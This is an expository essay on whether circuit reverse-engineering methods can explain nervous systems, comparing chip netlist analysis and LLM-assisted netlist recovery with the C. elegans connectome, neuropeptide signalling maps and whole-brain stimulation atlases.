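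Engineers use other clues for flip-flops. They find registers by looking for repetition, because flip-flops that hold the digits of one number usually update on the same control signals and have similar circuitry around them. Counters have a more specific pattern. Each flip-flop must take input from all the lower ones, because a digit in a binary counter flips only when all the digits below it are 1, as when 0111 becomes 1000. The program looks for that pattern and then uses a logic solver to check that the flip-flops work as a counter.

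Control logic, which determines what the other parts do next, has much less repetition. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers, describes methods for finding flip-flops whose outputs loop back to their own inputs and then tracing which state follows which. Someone then has to combine the control logic with the arithmetic into an algorithm and work out what the algorithm is for. The review found only manual methods for that last step.

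### How well it works

Subramanyan and colleagues' program identified 45% to 93% of the gates in eight test designs. It did best on the largest ones, which consist mostly of repeated arithmetic and storage, and worse on small designs with much irregular control logic. They also tried it on a commercial-scale chip with 375,090 elements, not counting memory cells. More than half were electrical padding such as buffers and delays. With these removed, the program identified 68% of the remaining gates.

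A gate counts as identified if the program has placed it in a named part. This falls short of understanding the chip, but the named parts are very useful to an analyst. In a small processor, Subramanyan and colleagues hid a sabotage circuit that would disable arithmetic after five consecutive instructions of one type. The program reported a counter that was absent from the clean design and a part that forced the arithmetic unit's output to zero. These give an analyst a good place to start among several thousand gates.

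Newer methods handle larger designs but often automate only part of the analysis. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) uses a neural network to find the flip-flops that hold a chip's control state in netlists with millions of gates. Karadağ and colleagues write that end-to-end automation "remains elusive" and that almost all the methods assume an error-free netlist, which is unrealistic when engineers extract the netlist from photographs. They could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 30 sets of published code or data they examined. In *ReverSim*, Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2023) cite a case study in which analysts automated much of the work on an unfamiliar real netlist but still had to inspect and correct the results by hand.

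Researchers have also started giving some of this work to language models. In *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model directed a set of analysis programs and recovered compact, readable code for all 30 circuits from a design contest, with a proof that each version matched the original. These circuits contained no memory, which makes the task much easier. The system can also work from a table of inputs and outputs, without the wiring. It identified a 256-row table as the multiplication of two four-digit binary numbers and a 65,536-row table as an exponential function. The second table has as many rows as the adding machine's, and again the system succeeded by checking it against functions it already had.

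Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, included circuits with memory. They removed all names from the netlists, cut each one into pieces and gave each piece to a separate copy of a language model to rewrite. A checking program had to prove that every rewrite was equivalent to the original. Because a gate-by-gate copy would also pass this check, they counted a success only if the new code removed more than 60% of the basic logic operations. By that standard they succeeded on 17 of 21 combinations of model and design, compared with 6 when a model received the whole netlist at once. The largest design they recovered with the final version had 4,909 gates. An earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate design, a subset of the Intel 80386 processor, in one of two runs.

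Where they cut the netlist mattered more than how small the pieces were. Their successful pieces each contained all the logic that sets the next value of a group of related flip-flops. When they instead grouped gates by density of connection, none of the 12 runs succeeded, even with the same kind of proof-checking. This is a warning for neuroscience, because researchers often divide brain wiring diagrams by density of connection too, and a tightly connected piece may not compute anything that has a name.

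None of these three groups worked on the 6502. Its designers laid it out by hand in the 1970s, and the groups' methods are meant for cleaner, more modern circuits. Enthusiasts have nevertheless used its netlist to explain much of its behaviour. NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* lists their work on how the chip times data movement and how it handles instructions the manufacturer never supported. They already knew from the chip's documentation that it was a processor with registers and an arithmetic unit.

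### Earlier thought experiments

The idea of studying a computer as if it were a brain is older than the chip study. Jonas and Kording cite mentions of it by Mel (2000), Marom (2009), Carandini (2012) and Brown (2014). Jonas told Science News that when he presented the results at the workshop, some of the audience said they had had the same idea ten years before.

*Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (Krauss and Schilling, 2020) retells Joshua Brown's version, a story in which neuroscientists find an alien computer. The first measures its overall electrical signals and finds higher voltages at the disk controller whenever the computer uses its disk. A brain-imaging researcher finds regions that become more active during certain tasks, then decides that only networks of regions matter, and finds one network that is active when the computer is idle.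 An electrophysiologist inserts electrodes and finds units with characteristic tuning. Each reports something true, but Brown doubts that any of them understands the computer. Jonas and Kording turned this kind of story into an experiment whose results others could check and dispute.

### Objections to the chip study

One complaint was that Jonas and Kording had used the methods naively, which they concede. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure is not comparable to decades of work by a whole field with specialized tools and theories. The history of netlist analysis partly supports him. Specialized tools do find adders, which none of the seven analyses of the 6502 did. But those tools were built for chips and took two decades of research to reach their present state. Lewicki agreed that data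 are necessary but not sufficient, and he wants theories that predict the details of a circuit from deeper principles.

The uncontrolled inputs seem a more damaging criticism, and the adder shows why.

 

A chip booting a game runs thousands of different operations, and the experimenter chooses none of them. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes how a patient experimenter could do better by varying the voltages on a single transistor, then on a handful until the basic gates become clear, then on a circuit the size of an adder, and finally using the wiring to fit the modules together. Tang and colleagues give a real example of why choosing inputs helps. Their language model could not get one circuit right until it tested sums of 511 and 512. The first contributed 511 to the output, but the second contributed −512, which is what happens when a circuit stores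 a signed number in ten binary digits.

Jonas and Kording accept this criticism but reply that neuroscientists rarely have such control, because even a simple laboratory task engages attention, perception and movement at once. That fairly describes much brain research, but it means the study tests lesion experiments with uncontrolled behaviour, not lesions in general.

Critics also objected that the study tested no hypotheses. Krauss and Schilling write that anyone who had supposed the chip did arithmetic could have predicted one-bit adders and looked for them. Jonas and Kording say almost the same thing in their own discussion. Netlist analysis supports their point, because every entry in the library is a hypothesis about what a group of gates might compute. The library isn't always enough, and Subramanyan and colleagues found the arithmetic unit of one small processor only after reading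 its instruction set to learn which operations to look for. Krauss and Schilling also cite the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who held that scientists cannot succeed by asking one small question after another, and they want researchers to build working models that perform the whole task.

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News. A brain varies its response to the same situation, has spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewires itself as it learns. It has no separate software, and evolution has specialized it for particular jobs. Most of these differences would make a brain harder to analyse than a chip, so they give no reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. The point about software is a stronger objection, because the apparent *Donkey Kong* transistors arose from three programs sharing general-purpose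 hardware, and lesions may be more informative in tissue that does only one job.

Jonas and Kording reply that brains also have modules that switch their inputs and outputs, and that the neat localization of function in brain models is only a rough approximation. They propose better theories of what to look for, tasks that isolate one computation, and analyses that search for structure at several levels. Engineers' methods already have all three. The library supplies the theory, the truth table covers every input, and the program groups slices into adders and adders into larger units.

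### What engineers know besides the wiring

Engineers also know exactly what each gate does, and Efe and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters. They took a circuit of only 43 gates and gave each type of gate a false label, such as OR for AND, so that an attacker would have the complete wiring but not know what the gates do. Simulations ruled out many ways of assigning functions to the labels, but 379 remained. Efe and colleagues tried the true assignment and eight of the others. The true one gave the shortest code, but the difference was only about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

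A connectome is more like this relabelled circuit than like the 6502's netlist. Jonas and Kording point out that researchers cannot yet reconstruct every neuron's input-output function along with its connections. In the relabelled circuit, at least, all gates with the same label did the same thing.

Efe and colleagues gave their language models no library of templates. To check that the models were not simply recalling published designs, they altered a public circuit so that it behaved differently, and their method still recovered it. But a model trained on a great deal of hardware code has seen many counters and adders, so it has probably learned the equivalent of a library.

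Engineers can assemble such a library because other engineers designed the parts, named them and reused them in later chips. Nobody has a similar library for nervous systems. Neuroscientists would have to build one from circuits already worked out in animals, and they could not be sure that the next animal, or the next brain region, uses the same parts.

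## The worm's complete wiring diagram: what it gives and what it leaves out

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long, was the first animal for which researchers had anything like a netlist. The usual laboratory form is a hermaphrodite with 302 neurons. The same cells appear in every worm, so biologists can give each one a name, such as AVA or PVT, and add an L or R for cells that come in left and right pairs.

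Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, chose the worm in the 1960s. Emmons (2015) recounts in *The beginning of connectomics* that Brenner wanted an animal with convenient genetics, some interesting behaviour and a nervous system small enough to describe completely. He planned to breed mutants that behaved oddly and then look for what had changed in their nervous systems, so he needed a map of a normal one.

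### Making and correcting the map

Synapses are too small for a light microscope, so Brenner's technician Nichol Thomson cut worms into long series of extremely thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. John White, who joined in 1969, tried to trace the neurons from slice to slice by computer, but the machine had only 64 kilobytes of memory, so he and Eileen Southgate traced them by hand. They wrote a coloured number on each neuron's cross-section in print after print. When two numbered tracks met at a branch, they erased one set of numbers and replaced it with the other.

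White and his colleagues published the wiring diagram in 1986. It included about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly between two cells. None of their series of slices covered a whole worm, so they combined series from several animals, matching cells in the regions where the series overlapped.

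In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), Varshney, Chen and colleagues filled a large gap in the map of the nerve cord along the belly and required every connection to appear in the records of both cells. Their map still combined parts of three worms, one of them a male, and they warned that it probably lacked many gap junctions, which are hard to recognise in the photographs.

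*Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes* (Cook, Jarrell and colleagues, 2019) added muscles and other organs to the map and re-examined the original photographs. It found that the 1986 map had confused the fibres of two neurons, DVB and PVT, and had swapped the left and right members of another pair partway along the body. It also reclassified several cell types, including three that had counted as motor neurons. *A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect* reports 2,194 connections between pairs of neurons outside the throat in the 2011 map and 3,565 in the 2019 map, although both maps drew on the same photographs.

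Worms with the same genes have somewhat different wiring, unlike 6502 chips, which all have the same netlist. *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2021) mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms of different ages, two of them adults. About 43% of the connections in the adult brain were not consistently present across animals. These were mostly weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each compared with 6.6 for stable connections, and they made up 16% of all synapses. A map of one worm is therefore a good guide to another's strong connections but a poor guide to its weak ones.

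### Reading function from the wiring

The map's first success came from the nerve cord along the belly. The motor neurons there fell into a few groups, and their shapes and connections suggested that one group drives forward crawling, another drives backward crawling, and a third inhibits muscles to help produce the body's wave. A few interneurons (cells that link other neurons) seemed to select the direction. White, John Sulston and Martin Chalfie tested these roles by killing each type of cell with a laser, and the worms lost the expected movements. Chalfie and Sulston worked out the worm's response to a light touch in a similar way.

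The map also explained a mutant's behavior, as Brenner had hoped. Worms with a defective *unc-4* gene crawl forward normally but curl up when they should reverse. White found that their motor neurons had the right shapes, but the belly-side motor neurons for backward movement received input from the interneurons for forward movement.

Researchers had much less success with the nerve ring, the dense bundle in the head that controls most of the worm's behaviour. Information clearly flows from sensory cells towards muscles, but Emmons writes that one can get from almost any neuron to almost any other in a few steps, and no separate circuits stood out. The nerve cord was easier because its motor neurons connect directly to muscles, whose function is obvious. Touch neurons were also easy to interpret because they lie just under the skin. An interneuron in the nerve ring receives input from other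 neurons and sends output to other neurons, so researchers can infer little about its function from its connections until they know what those neurons do.

Graph analysis treats neurons as points and connections as lines to show broader patterns in the wiring. Varshney and colleagues found that the AVA and AVB cells have unusually many gap-junction partners, which fits their known roles in directing backward and forward crawling. In *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, Emmons (2024) divided the newer map into ten communities of neurons and matched them to broad kinds of behaviour. He also writes that the functions of many neurons are still unknown.

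### What the photographs don't show

**Sign and strength.** An electron micrograph of a worm synapse shows which cell sends the signal but not whether it excites or inhibits the receiver. Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, studied a pathway that helps the worm steer towards salt. It runs from the salt-sensing ASE neurons through two kinds of interneuron, AIY and AIZ, to the SMB motor neurons, which control how far the head swings. The pathway has three chemical synapses, so there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations of signs. In the four with an even number of inhibitory synapses, a rise in activity at the start tends to produce a rise at the end. In the other four, it tends to produce a fall. The wiring diagram doesn't show which combination the worm has. Researchers can find out by stimulating one neuron while recording others, and they have since done this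 across much of the worm's head.

The number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to the strength of their connection, partly because a connection's effect can change with the stimulus. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (DiLoreto, Chute et al., 2019) describes how a touch on the nose weakly activates ASH, a sensory neuron that makes the worm back away from harm. The signal ASH sends then acts on one type of receptor in the next cell. A highly concentrated solution activates ASH more strongly, and the signal also acts on a second type of receptor.

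**How each neuron responds.** Most worm neurons don't fire spikes. Their voltage changes by degrees, and neurons differ in how it changes. Naudin, Jiménez Laredo and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models with generalization capability for non-spiking neurons*, used recordings from three of them. For each neuron, the experimenters held the voltage *V* at a series of values and measured the steady current I∞(V) that flowed through the cell's membrane. If they then inject a constant current *I*, the voltage can settle only where

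I∞(V) = I

In AIY, the steady-state current I∞ always rises with voltage, so each injected current gives one resting voltage. In AFD, a sensory neuron, I∞ rises, dips and rises again, so some injected currents allow two. Interpolation between the published values suggests that at 3 picoamps AFD can settle at about −63 or −39 millivolts, depending on where it started. At 4 picoamps the lower resting voltage no longer exists, and a cell that was there jumps to about −36 millivolts. The same increase moves AIY by only about 3 millivolts. The neurons' connections don't show that AFD's voltage can jump while AIY's changes gradually.

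Worms learn and remember. A worm that has lost its food goes back to the salt level and temperature at which it last ate. Worms that have encountered salt together with something unpleasant learn to avoid salt, so the pathway that steers an untrained worm towards salt cannot have a single fixed effect. A map made from one dead worm doesn't show which of its connections experience had altered.

A worm may react differently to the same event from one moment to the next, depending on its internal state, even though its anatomy is the same. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) reports that touch makes certain sensory neurons release a small protein-like molecule called FLP-20, which leaves the animal more responsive and more active for a short time. According to DiLoreto and colleagues, hermaphrodites normally flee a pheromone that the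 ADL neurons detect, but the state of a hub neuron called RMG can suppress this reaction by altering gap junctions.

**Signals outside synapses.** The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, and Varshney and colleagues left them out of their network analysis because they lacked connections to other neurons. Yet the worm dies without them, which is true of very few neurons. Other neurons can signal to them with chemicals that diffuse through the surrounding tissue.

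### The wireless network

The worm's wiring diagram is nearly complete. As Brenner liked to tell sceptics, "There are no other wires, we know *all* the wires!" But the diagram doesn't show the neuropeptides, such as FLP-20, that neurons also use to communicate. These are short chains of amino acids that can drift to distant cells. Taylor, Santpere and colleagues (2021), in *Molecular topography of an entire nervous system*, measured which genes are active in every type of worm neuron. On average, a type uses about 23 neuropeptide genes and 36 genes for neuropeptide receptors.

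Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues used these data to draft a connectome of neuropeptide signalling. They started from laboratory tests of more than 55,000 possible peptide-receptor pairings and kept 92 pairs of genes whose products interact at low concentrations. They drew a connection from neuron A to neuron B if A makes a peptide, B makes the matching receptor, and the two have fibres in the same nerve bundle. A looser version requires only that the fibres lie in the same region of the body.

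A stricter rule would let a peptide reach only neurons in the same layer of the nerve ring, where cells touch one another, but gene activity is evidence against it. Of 23 receptors with a single known partner, 21 appeared on at least one neuron that touched no cell making the matching peptide, where the receptor would be useless if peptides could not travel.

| | Chemical synapses | Neuropeptides (same-bundle rule) |
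|---|---|---|
| Share of possible connections present | 2.5% | 34% |
| Highly connected neurons | 10 have more than 50 connections | More than half have over 200 |
| "Rich club" of hubs that connect heavily to each other | 11 neurons | 156 neurons |
| Best-connected neurons | Interneurons that direct crawling, such as AVA and AVB | AVK, PVQ, PVT and PVR |
| Throat neurons | Almost cut off from the rest | Closely linked to the rest under the looser rule |

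The hubs of the synaptic and peptide networks overlap only in part. All 11 members of the synaptic rich club are among the 25 best-connected neurons in the peptide network. But six cells (the AVK and PVQ pairs, PVT and PVR) have more peptide connections than any of those 11 and only ordinary numbers of synaptic partners. AVK and PVT make none of the usual fast neurotransmitters, and earlier experiments linked both to sleep or arousal. Researchers know little about what PVQ and PVR do. Someone choosing neurons to study by synapse count would have had no particular reason to pick these six.

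Only about 5% of the peptide connections join neurons that a chemical synapse also joins. But these 1,522 shared pairs make up roughly two-thirds of all the synaptic connections, so most synaptically connected pairs could also exchange slower peptide signals.

The draft peptide map shows which neurons could signal to which, but not when a neuron releases its peptides, how far they spread in a living worm, or what they do on arrival. It is also too dense to read as a circuit diagram. Standard methods for finding modules found none until Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues removed most of the weaker connections. In *Every route counts, but some count more*, Valverde-Albacete (2026) tries to simplify worm networks by assuming that the strongest route between neurons prevails, instead of adding all routes together. In five of them, this left a handful of dominant feedback loops, some of which match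 known circuits.

### Building a model from the map

Izquierdo and Beer asked how much of a behaviour the wiring could explain. They studied klinotaxis, in which a worm crawling forward gradually bends its path towards higher salt as its head sweeps from side to side.

They first had to find the circuit. Keeping every path from ASE to SMB left 88% of the worm's neurons and 94% of its contacts. They then kept only paths of three connections, the shortest length that let every ASE cell reach every SMB cell, leaving 23 neurons. After they dropped pairs of neurons joined by a single contact, only AIY and AIZ remained between ASE and SMB. Earlier experiments had already implicated both in klinotaxis, and the search had not used that fact, so the result counts in favour of the wiring map. But they had chosen ASE and SMB because of experiments that involved killing cells. When the search instead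 started with all the chemical-sensing neurons and all the head motor neurons, the smallest set of paths that fully linked them still contained 88% of the worm's neurons.

The map didn't show whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, how strong it was, or how the neurons responded to input, so Izquierdo and Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to fill in these values. The algorithm started with random values, tested how well each simulated worm climbed a salt gradient, kept the better worms, varied them and repeated this for 300 generations. They ran it 100 times. Seventeen runs failed to produce a competent worm, and 27 produced very good ones, which also coped with a gradient of a different shape.

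The 27 good worms all steered on the same principle. Rising salt reduced the difference between the motor signals to the two sides of the neck, so the worm's path straightened. Falling salt increased the difference, so the worm turned more sharply. But their parameters varied widely. Of the 54 AIY cells in the 27 networks, 26 responded differently to rises and falls in salt, 12 responded to both without distinguishing them, 10 responded to only one, and 6 did not respond at all. Neurobiologists use the term degeneracy when different underlying settings produce the same behaviour, and they have also found it in a real circuit in crabs.

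The variety among the networks showed which experiments would be informative. Removing one AIZ cell harmed steering in all 27 networks, while removing one AIY cell was disastrous in most and harmless in some. Izquierdo and Beer therefore proposed killing single AIY cells in real worms. If losing one impaired steering and losing the other didn't, that would rule out a whole class of solutions. They regard their minimal circuit as a starting point, to which modellers should add neurons when it fails.

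However, a model that behaves correctly is weak evidence that its wiring matters, because enough fitting can make almost any network produce the right behavior. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, but they call the result "biologically meaningless". Izquierdo and Beer's study is less exposed to this objection because they fitted the circuit itself, in a worm-like body, and derived predictions that could fail. They did not, though, check whether the same circuit with shuffled wiring would have steered as well.

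*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) did include shuffled controls, though on different tasks. In reservoir computing, a network stays fixed and only a small output layer learns. Randomised networks often outperformed the worm's wiring, and the results varied considerably with the setup and with how researchers had derived the connectome. This is evidence against the wiring being better at computation in general. It is weaker evidence on whether the wiring suits a worm, because the tasks were general benchmarks that didn't involve the worm's body or surroundings.

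OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has the more ambitious aim of simulating an adult worm with all 959 body cells and testing it against recordings and behaviour. One of its programs builds neural networks from the connectome, and another, called Sibernetic, simulates the body with about 100,000 particles. OpenWorm's roadmap describes the core simulation as functional but still stabilizing, with 83 issues to resolve. The project's *Projects Overview* lists the neural and body simulations as "active". It marks the software for comparing the simulated worm's behaviour with a real one's as "revival needed", so after 15 years the project has no maintained way to tell how closely its simulation behaves like a worm.

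Missing measurements are an obvious reason. OpenWorm's updates describe newer models of individual neurons, built from data on the currents that flow through them, which should help. A lack of money is probably another reason. In 2026 White won a share of the Wiley Prize for his work on the map and gave it to the project. *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* (2026) describes the donation as the largest single gift OpenWorm has received.

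### Whether the map fell short

Cornelia Bargmann, who studies *C. elegans*, and Eve Marder, who studies the nervous systems of crabs and lobsters, hold that a wiring diagram is necessary but not sufficient for understanding what a nervous system does. Varshney and colleagues take nearly the same position more cautiously, calling the wiring "likely necessary". The missing signs, response properties and peptides support the claim that the diagram is not sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on the question. Explaining why *unc-4* mutants cannot reverse requires knowing which cells connect to which, but the synaptic map is almost no help with the CAN neurons.

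The worm's history can also be read as a success, because nobody meant the map to reveal function unaided. Brenner wrote in 1973 that behaviour is "very remote from the elementary actions of genes", and his programme always paired the wiring with mutants. Emmons adds that knowing the structure let Brenner separate the question of how genes build the nervous system from the question of how the nervous system produces behaviour. By that standard the map succeeded, since researchers used it to decide which cells to kill and to work out what had gone wrong in a mutant. The complaint that biologists have had the connectome since 1986 and still cannot explain the worm is then not a fair criticism of the project, although it is a fair reply to anyone who expects a larger connectome to explain a larger brain by itself.

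Emmons makes a stronger claim about the male's tail, which controls mating. His group mapped its connections, measured the size of each one, and used graph methods to pick out working sub-circuits. He concludes that the static structure was interpretable when analysed in the right way. The tail is a favourable case because it has its own sensory cells and muscles and a fairly well-defined job. For the interneurons of the nerve ring, which serve many behaviours, the same kind of analysis has so far produced broad groupings and suggestions for experiments.

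## Recording, stimulating and silencing neurons

A wiring diagram such as the worm's shows where signals could travel. Researchers record, stimulate or silence neurons to find out where signals do travel and whether they matter. A made-up circuit shows how all three methods can mislead. Neuron A excites B, C and D. B and D can each make a muscle contract, but B also inhibits D and normally keeps it quiet. C has no effect on the muscle.

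| Experiment | Result | Tempting but wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Record all four neurons during a movement | A, B and C are active and D is silent | C helps to move the muscle and D cannot |
| Stimulate A | B and C respond and the muscle contracts | A connects directly to the muscle |
| Silence B | D takes over and the muscle still contracts | B plays no part in the movement |

### Recording a worm's head

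Researchers can watch most of the neurons in a worm's head at once. They breed worms whose neurons make a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises inside the cell, which happens when the cell is active. A microscope scans the head a few times a second. To simplify the recordings, researchers often use principal component analysis. Like the factorization of the microprocessor's activity, it looks for a few patterns, called principal components, that account for most of the variation, but it allows negative values, so one pattern can combine a rise in some neurons with a fall in others.

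In early recordings of this kind, the main patterns corresponded to commands for movement. Activity switched between groups of neurons that drive forward crawling, backward crawling, and turns towards the back or the belly. Paralysed worms show such patterns too, so the patterns can't simply be the sensation of moving. The recordings also showed that a change of direction involves neurons in much of the head, not just the few interneurons identified from the wiring map.

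But a widespread pattern does little to identify the neurons that produce it. Yezerets, Mudrik and Charles (2025), in *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity*, note that almost any single neuron gives some indication of whether the worm is crawling forwards or backwards. A researcher who finds that one neuron tracks reversals has therefore learned very little about what that neuron does.

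Three patterns may also be too few. Rusu, Cecere and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for analyzing global Caenorhabditis elegans neural activity*, recorded paralysed worms while pulses of bacteria, the worm's food, flowed past their noses. The first three principal components accounted for only about 37% of the variation. Using a different method, they estimated that the activity had about eight dimensions when food came and went, and about four when the worms received only plain liquid. The number of dominant patterns therefore depends partly on the stimulus, which fits Gao and Ganguli's argument that richer tasks reveal more than repeated simple ones.

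Rusu and colleagues sorted many of the active neurons into six groups. Two responded to food arriving or leaving, and four were linked to forward movement, backward movement and the two kinds of turn. Activity in the food-sensing groups peaked within 15 seconds of a change in food, while the movement groups responded most strongly to changes from tens of seconds earlier. This suggests that signals flow from sensing to movement, but it doesn't show which neurons carry them. The recordings covered only 50 to 100 of the head's 189 neurons in each worm.

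Their map of how the neurons relate to each other is also easy to misread. They defined the distance between two neurons as 2(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between their activities. Squaring r removes its sign, so two neurons with a correlation of 0.9 are as close as two with a correlation of −0.9, at a distance of 0.38. In maps that combined several worms, the forward and backward groups landed near each other even though they drive opposite movements. The groups separated when Rusu and colleagues mapped each worm individually. The closeness was a real feature of the data, but it did not mean that the groups had similar functions.

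A neuron's role can also change. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded brain activity and behaviour together and worked out which behaviours each neuron's activity reflected. According to Yezerets and colleagues, 20% to 30% of the neurons changed what they reflected between the first and second halves of a single recording. Yezerets and colleagues account for this by modelling the worm's activity as a changing blend of ten fixed patterns of interaction, so one neuron's influence on another can strengthen or weaken from moment to moment. Scholz, Linder and colleagues, in *Reading the mind of the worm*, found that the same worm's brain activity differed greatly between moving freely and being held still.

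### Inferring influence from recordings alone

Some researchers try to work out from recordings which neurons influence which. The Granger analysis of the microprocessor was an attempt at this, and two parts of the chip that shared an input fooled it. Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, address a different source of error, which arises when influences act over more than one time step. Suppose a neuron's activity x depends on its last two values:

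x(t+1) = 0.3x(t) + 0.5x(t−1) + noise

In this system, the correlation between successive values is 0.6. An analyst who looks only at x(t) and x(t+1) will estimate the immediate influence as 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, twice the true value, because the estimate includes part of the effect of x(t−1). Kinger and colleagues avoid this error by including every intermediate moment, and their method doesn't require the influences to be linear.

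Kinger and colleagues applied their method for inferring links between neurons to 21 worm recordings, and the results matched the wiring diagram better than those from existing methods. But an unrecorded neuron can still make two others appear connected. Kinger and colleagues prove that this biases the estimate by an amount that depends on how the hidden neurons' activity relates to that of the recorded ones. They argue that the bias is small in a worm, because researchers can reliably identify 231 of its 302 neurons. The problem would be much worse in a mammal, where a recording covers a tiny fraction of the cells. The method is also limited by timing, because the recordings have one measurement every 250 milliseconds and a fast synapse acts within tens of milliseconds, so a signal can cross several synapses between measurements.

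### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured which neurons influence which by activating them one at a time. They bred worms in which every neuron made both a calcium indicator and a protein that lets light activate the cell. They held each worm still, aimed light at one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and watched the other neurons in the head for 30 seconds before choosing another. A session lasted up to 40 minutes, so one worm allowed at most about 80 stimulations. By combining data from 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head, between 1 and 59 times each.

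A pair counted as functionally connected only if the second neuron responded reliably to the first. By this standard, 1,310 pairs, about 6%, were connected. Other pairs reliably showed no response, and for many the data weren't good enough to decide, so 1,310 is a lower bound. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory, which is probably also an underestimate, because a neuron that is already quiet can't show a drop in activity. Results for most pairs varied between trials. The second neuron might respond on one trial and not on the next, and sometimes the direction of the response changed.

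A functional connection in this atlas is the total effect of one neuron on another over every route between them, so it does not require a direct synapse. Functionally connected pairs were on average 2.1 steps apart in the wiring diagram. Pairs with a direct synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than other pairs, but a large fraction of directly wired pairs showed no functional connection.

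Comparing the atlas with synapse counts would therefore be unfair, since a count describes only the direct route. Randi and colleagues instead simulated the whole network. They set the strengths of its connections from the wiring diagram, estimated the signs from gene activity, made common assumptions about timing, and stimulated each simulated neuron. Pairs with large simulated responses did tend to have larger real ones. Overall, though, the match was poor, as measured by

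R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the measured response of pair i, ŷᵢ is the predicted response and ȳ is the average of all the measured responses. A perfect prediction scores 1. Guessing the average for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, so it did worse than that flat guess. This is possible because Randi and colleagues could rescale the simulated responses by a single factor but couldn't shift them all up or down.

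They then fitted the connection strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding any connection absent from the wiring diagram. The match improved but remained poor.

### Signals that the wiring doesn't carry

Part of the mismatch comes from molecules that diffuse between neurons outside synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a defect in *unc-31*, a gene neurons need to release neuropeptides and some other diffusing signals. The mutants' responses matched the wiring somewhat better than normal worms' did, but still not well.

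The neuron RID, for example, has few outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on the neurons URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, and their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. The three neurons have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to them depend on single synaptic contacts that appear in only one of four wiring diagrams.

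Randi and colleagues then searched for pairs that were reliably connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants. They found 53, which apparently communicate only outside synapses. Most of these have matching peptides and receptors, and they responded about as quickly as other pairs, which is surprising because peptide signalling was usually thought to be slow and diffuse. The search would have missed any pair that communicates both through synapses and outside them. It might also have included a few pairs whose synapses work only when a peptide is present, since losing the peptide would silence them.

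The atlas also predicted activity in unstimulated worms better than the wiring did. Randi and colleagues measured which neurons tended to be active together in these worms. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the simulation based on wiring did somewhat better, and a simulation built from the measured responses did best, especially when the researchers drove it through a chosen set of six neurons.

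This is good evidence that measured responses contain information that the wiring lacks, but the worms in both experiments were immobilized. Scholz and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the atlas would do as well for a crawling worm. The added genes also slowed the animals, which averaged 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second when free to move, against 0.15 for ordinary worms. Because Randi and colleagues stimulated one neuron at a time, they could not detect a neuron that responds only when two inputs arrive together, as an AND gate on a chip does.

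### Do the networks have the same shape?

Two networks can differ in many individual connections and still share an overall organization. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) applied the same analysis to the wiring diagram and Randi's atlas to look for a shared organization.

| | Wiring | Measured signals |
|---|---|---|
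| Connections among 188 head neurons | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Modules | 20 | 6 |
| How much likelier left-right partners were to share a module than not | 38 times | 2 times |
| Hubs that connect heavily to each other | Mostly interneurons | Sensory, inter- and motor neurons in similar numbers |

The modules of the wired and functional networks hardly matched, scoring 0.105 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The one clear exception was the throat, which formed its own module in both networks and has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. The only hubs the networks shared were AVEL and AVER, a pair of interneurons involved in crawling backwards. Across all the neurons, the number of wired connections and the number of functional ones had a correlation of only 0.22.

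Some of this mismatch may come from uneven measurement. Neurons that Randi and colleagues had observed more often tended to have more functional connections (correlation 0.71). Dvali and colleagues show that this can't fully explain which neurons were hubs, and the differences between the modules remained when they changed the threshold for counting a connection. Still, like the netlist experiments, the results cast doubt on dividing a brain into parts by clusters in its wiring. Only the most extreme features of the worm's wiring, such as the near-isolation of the throat, reliably showed up in its signals.

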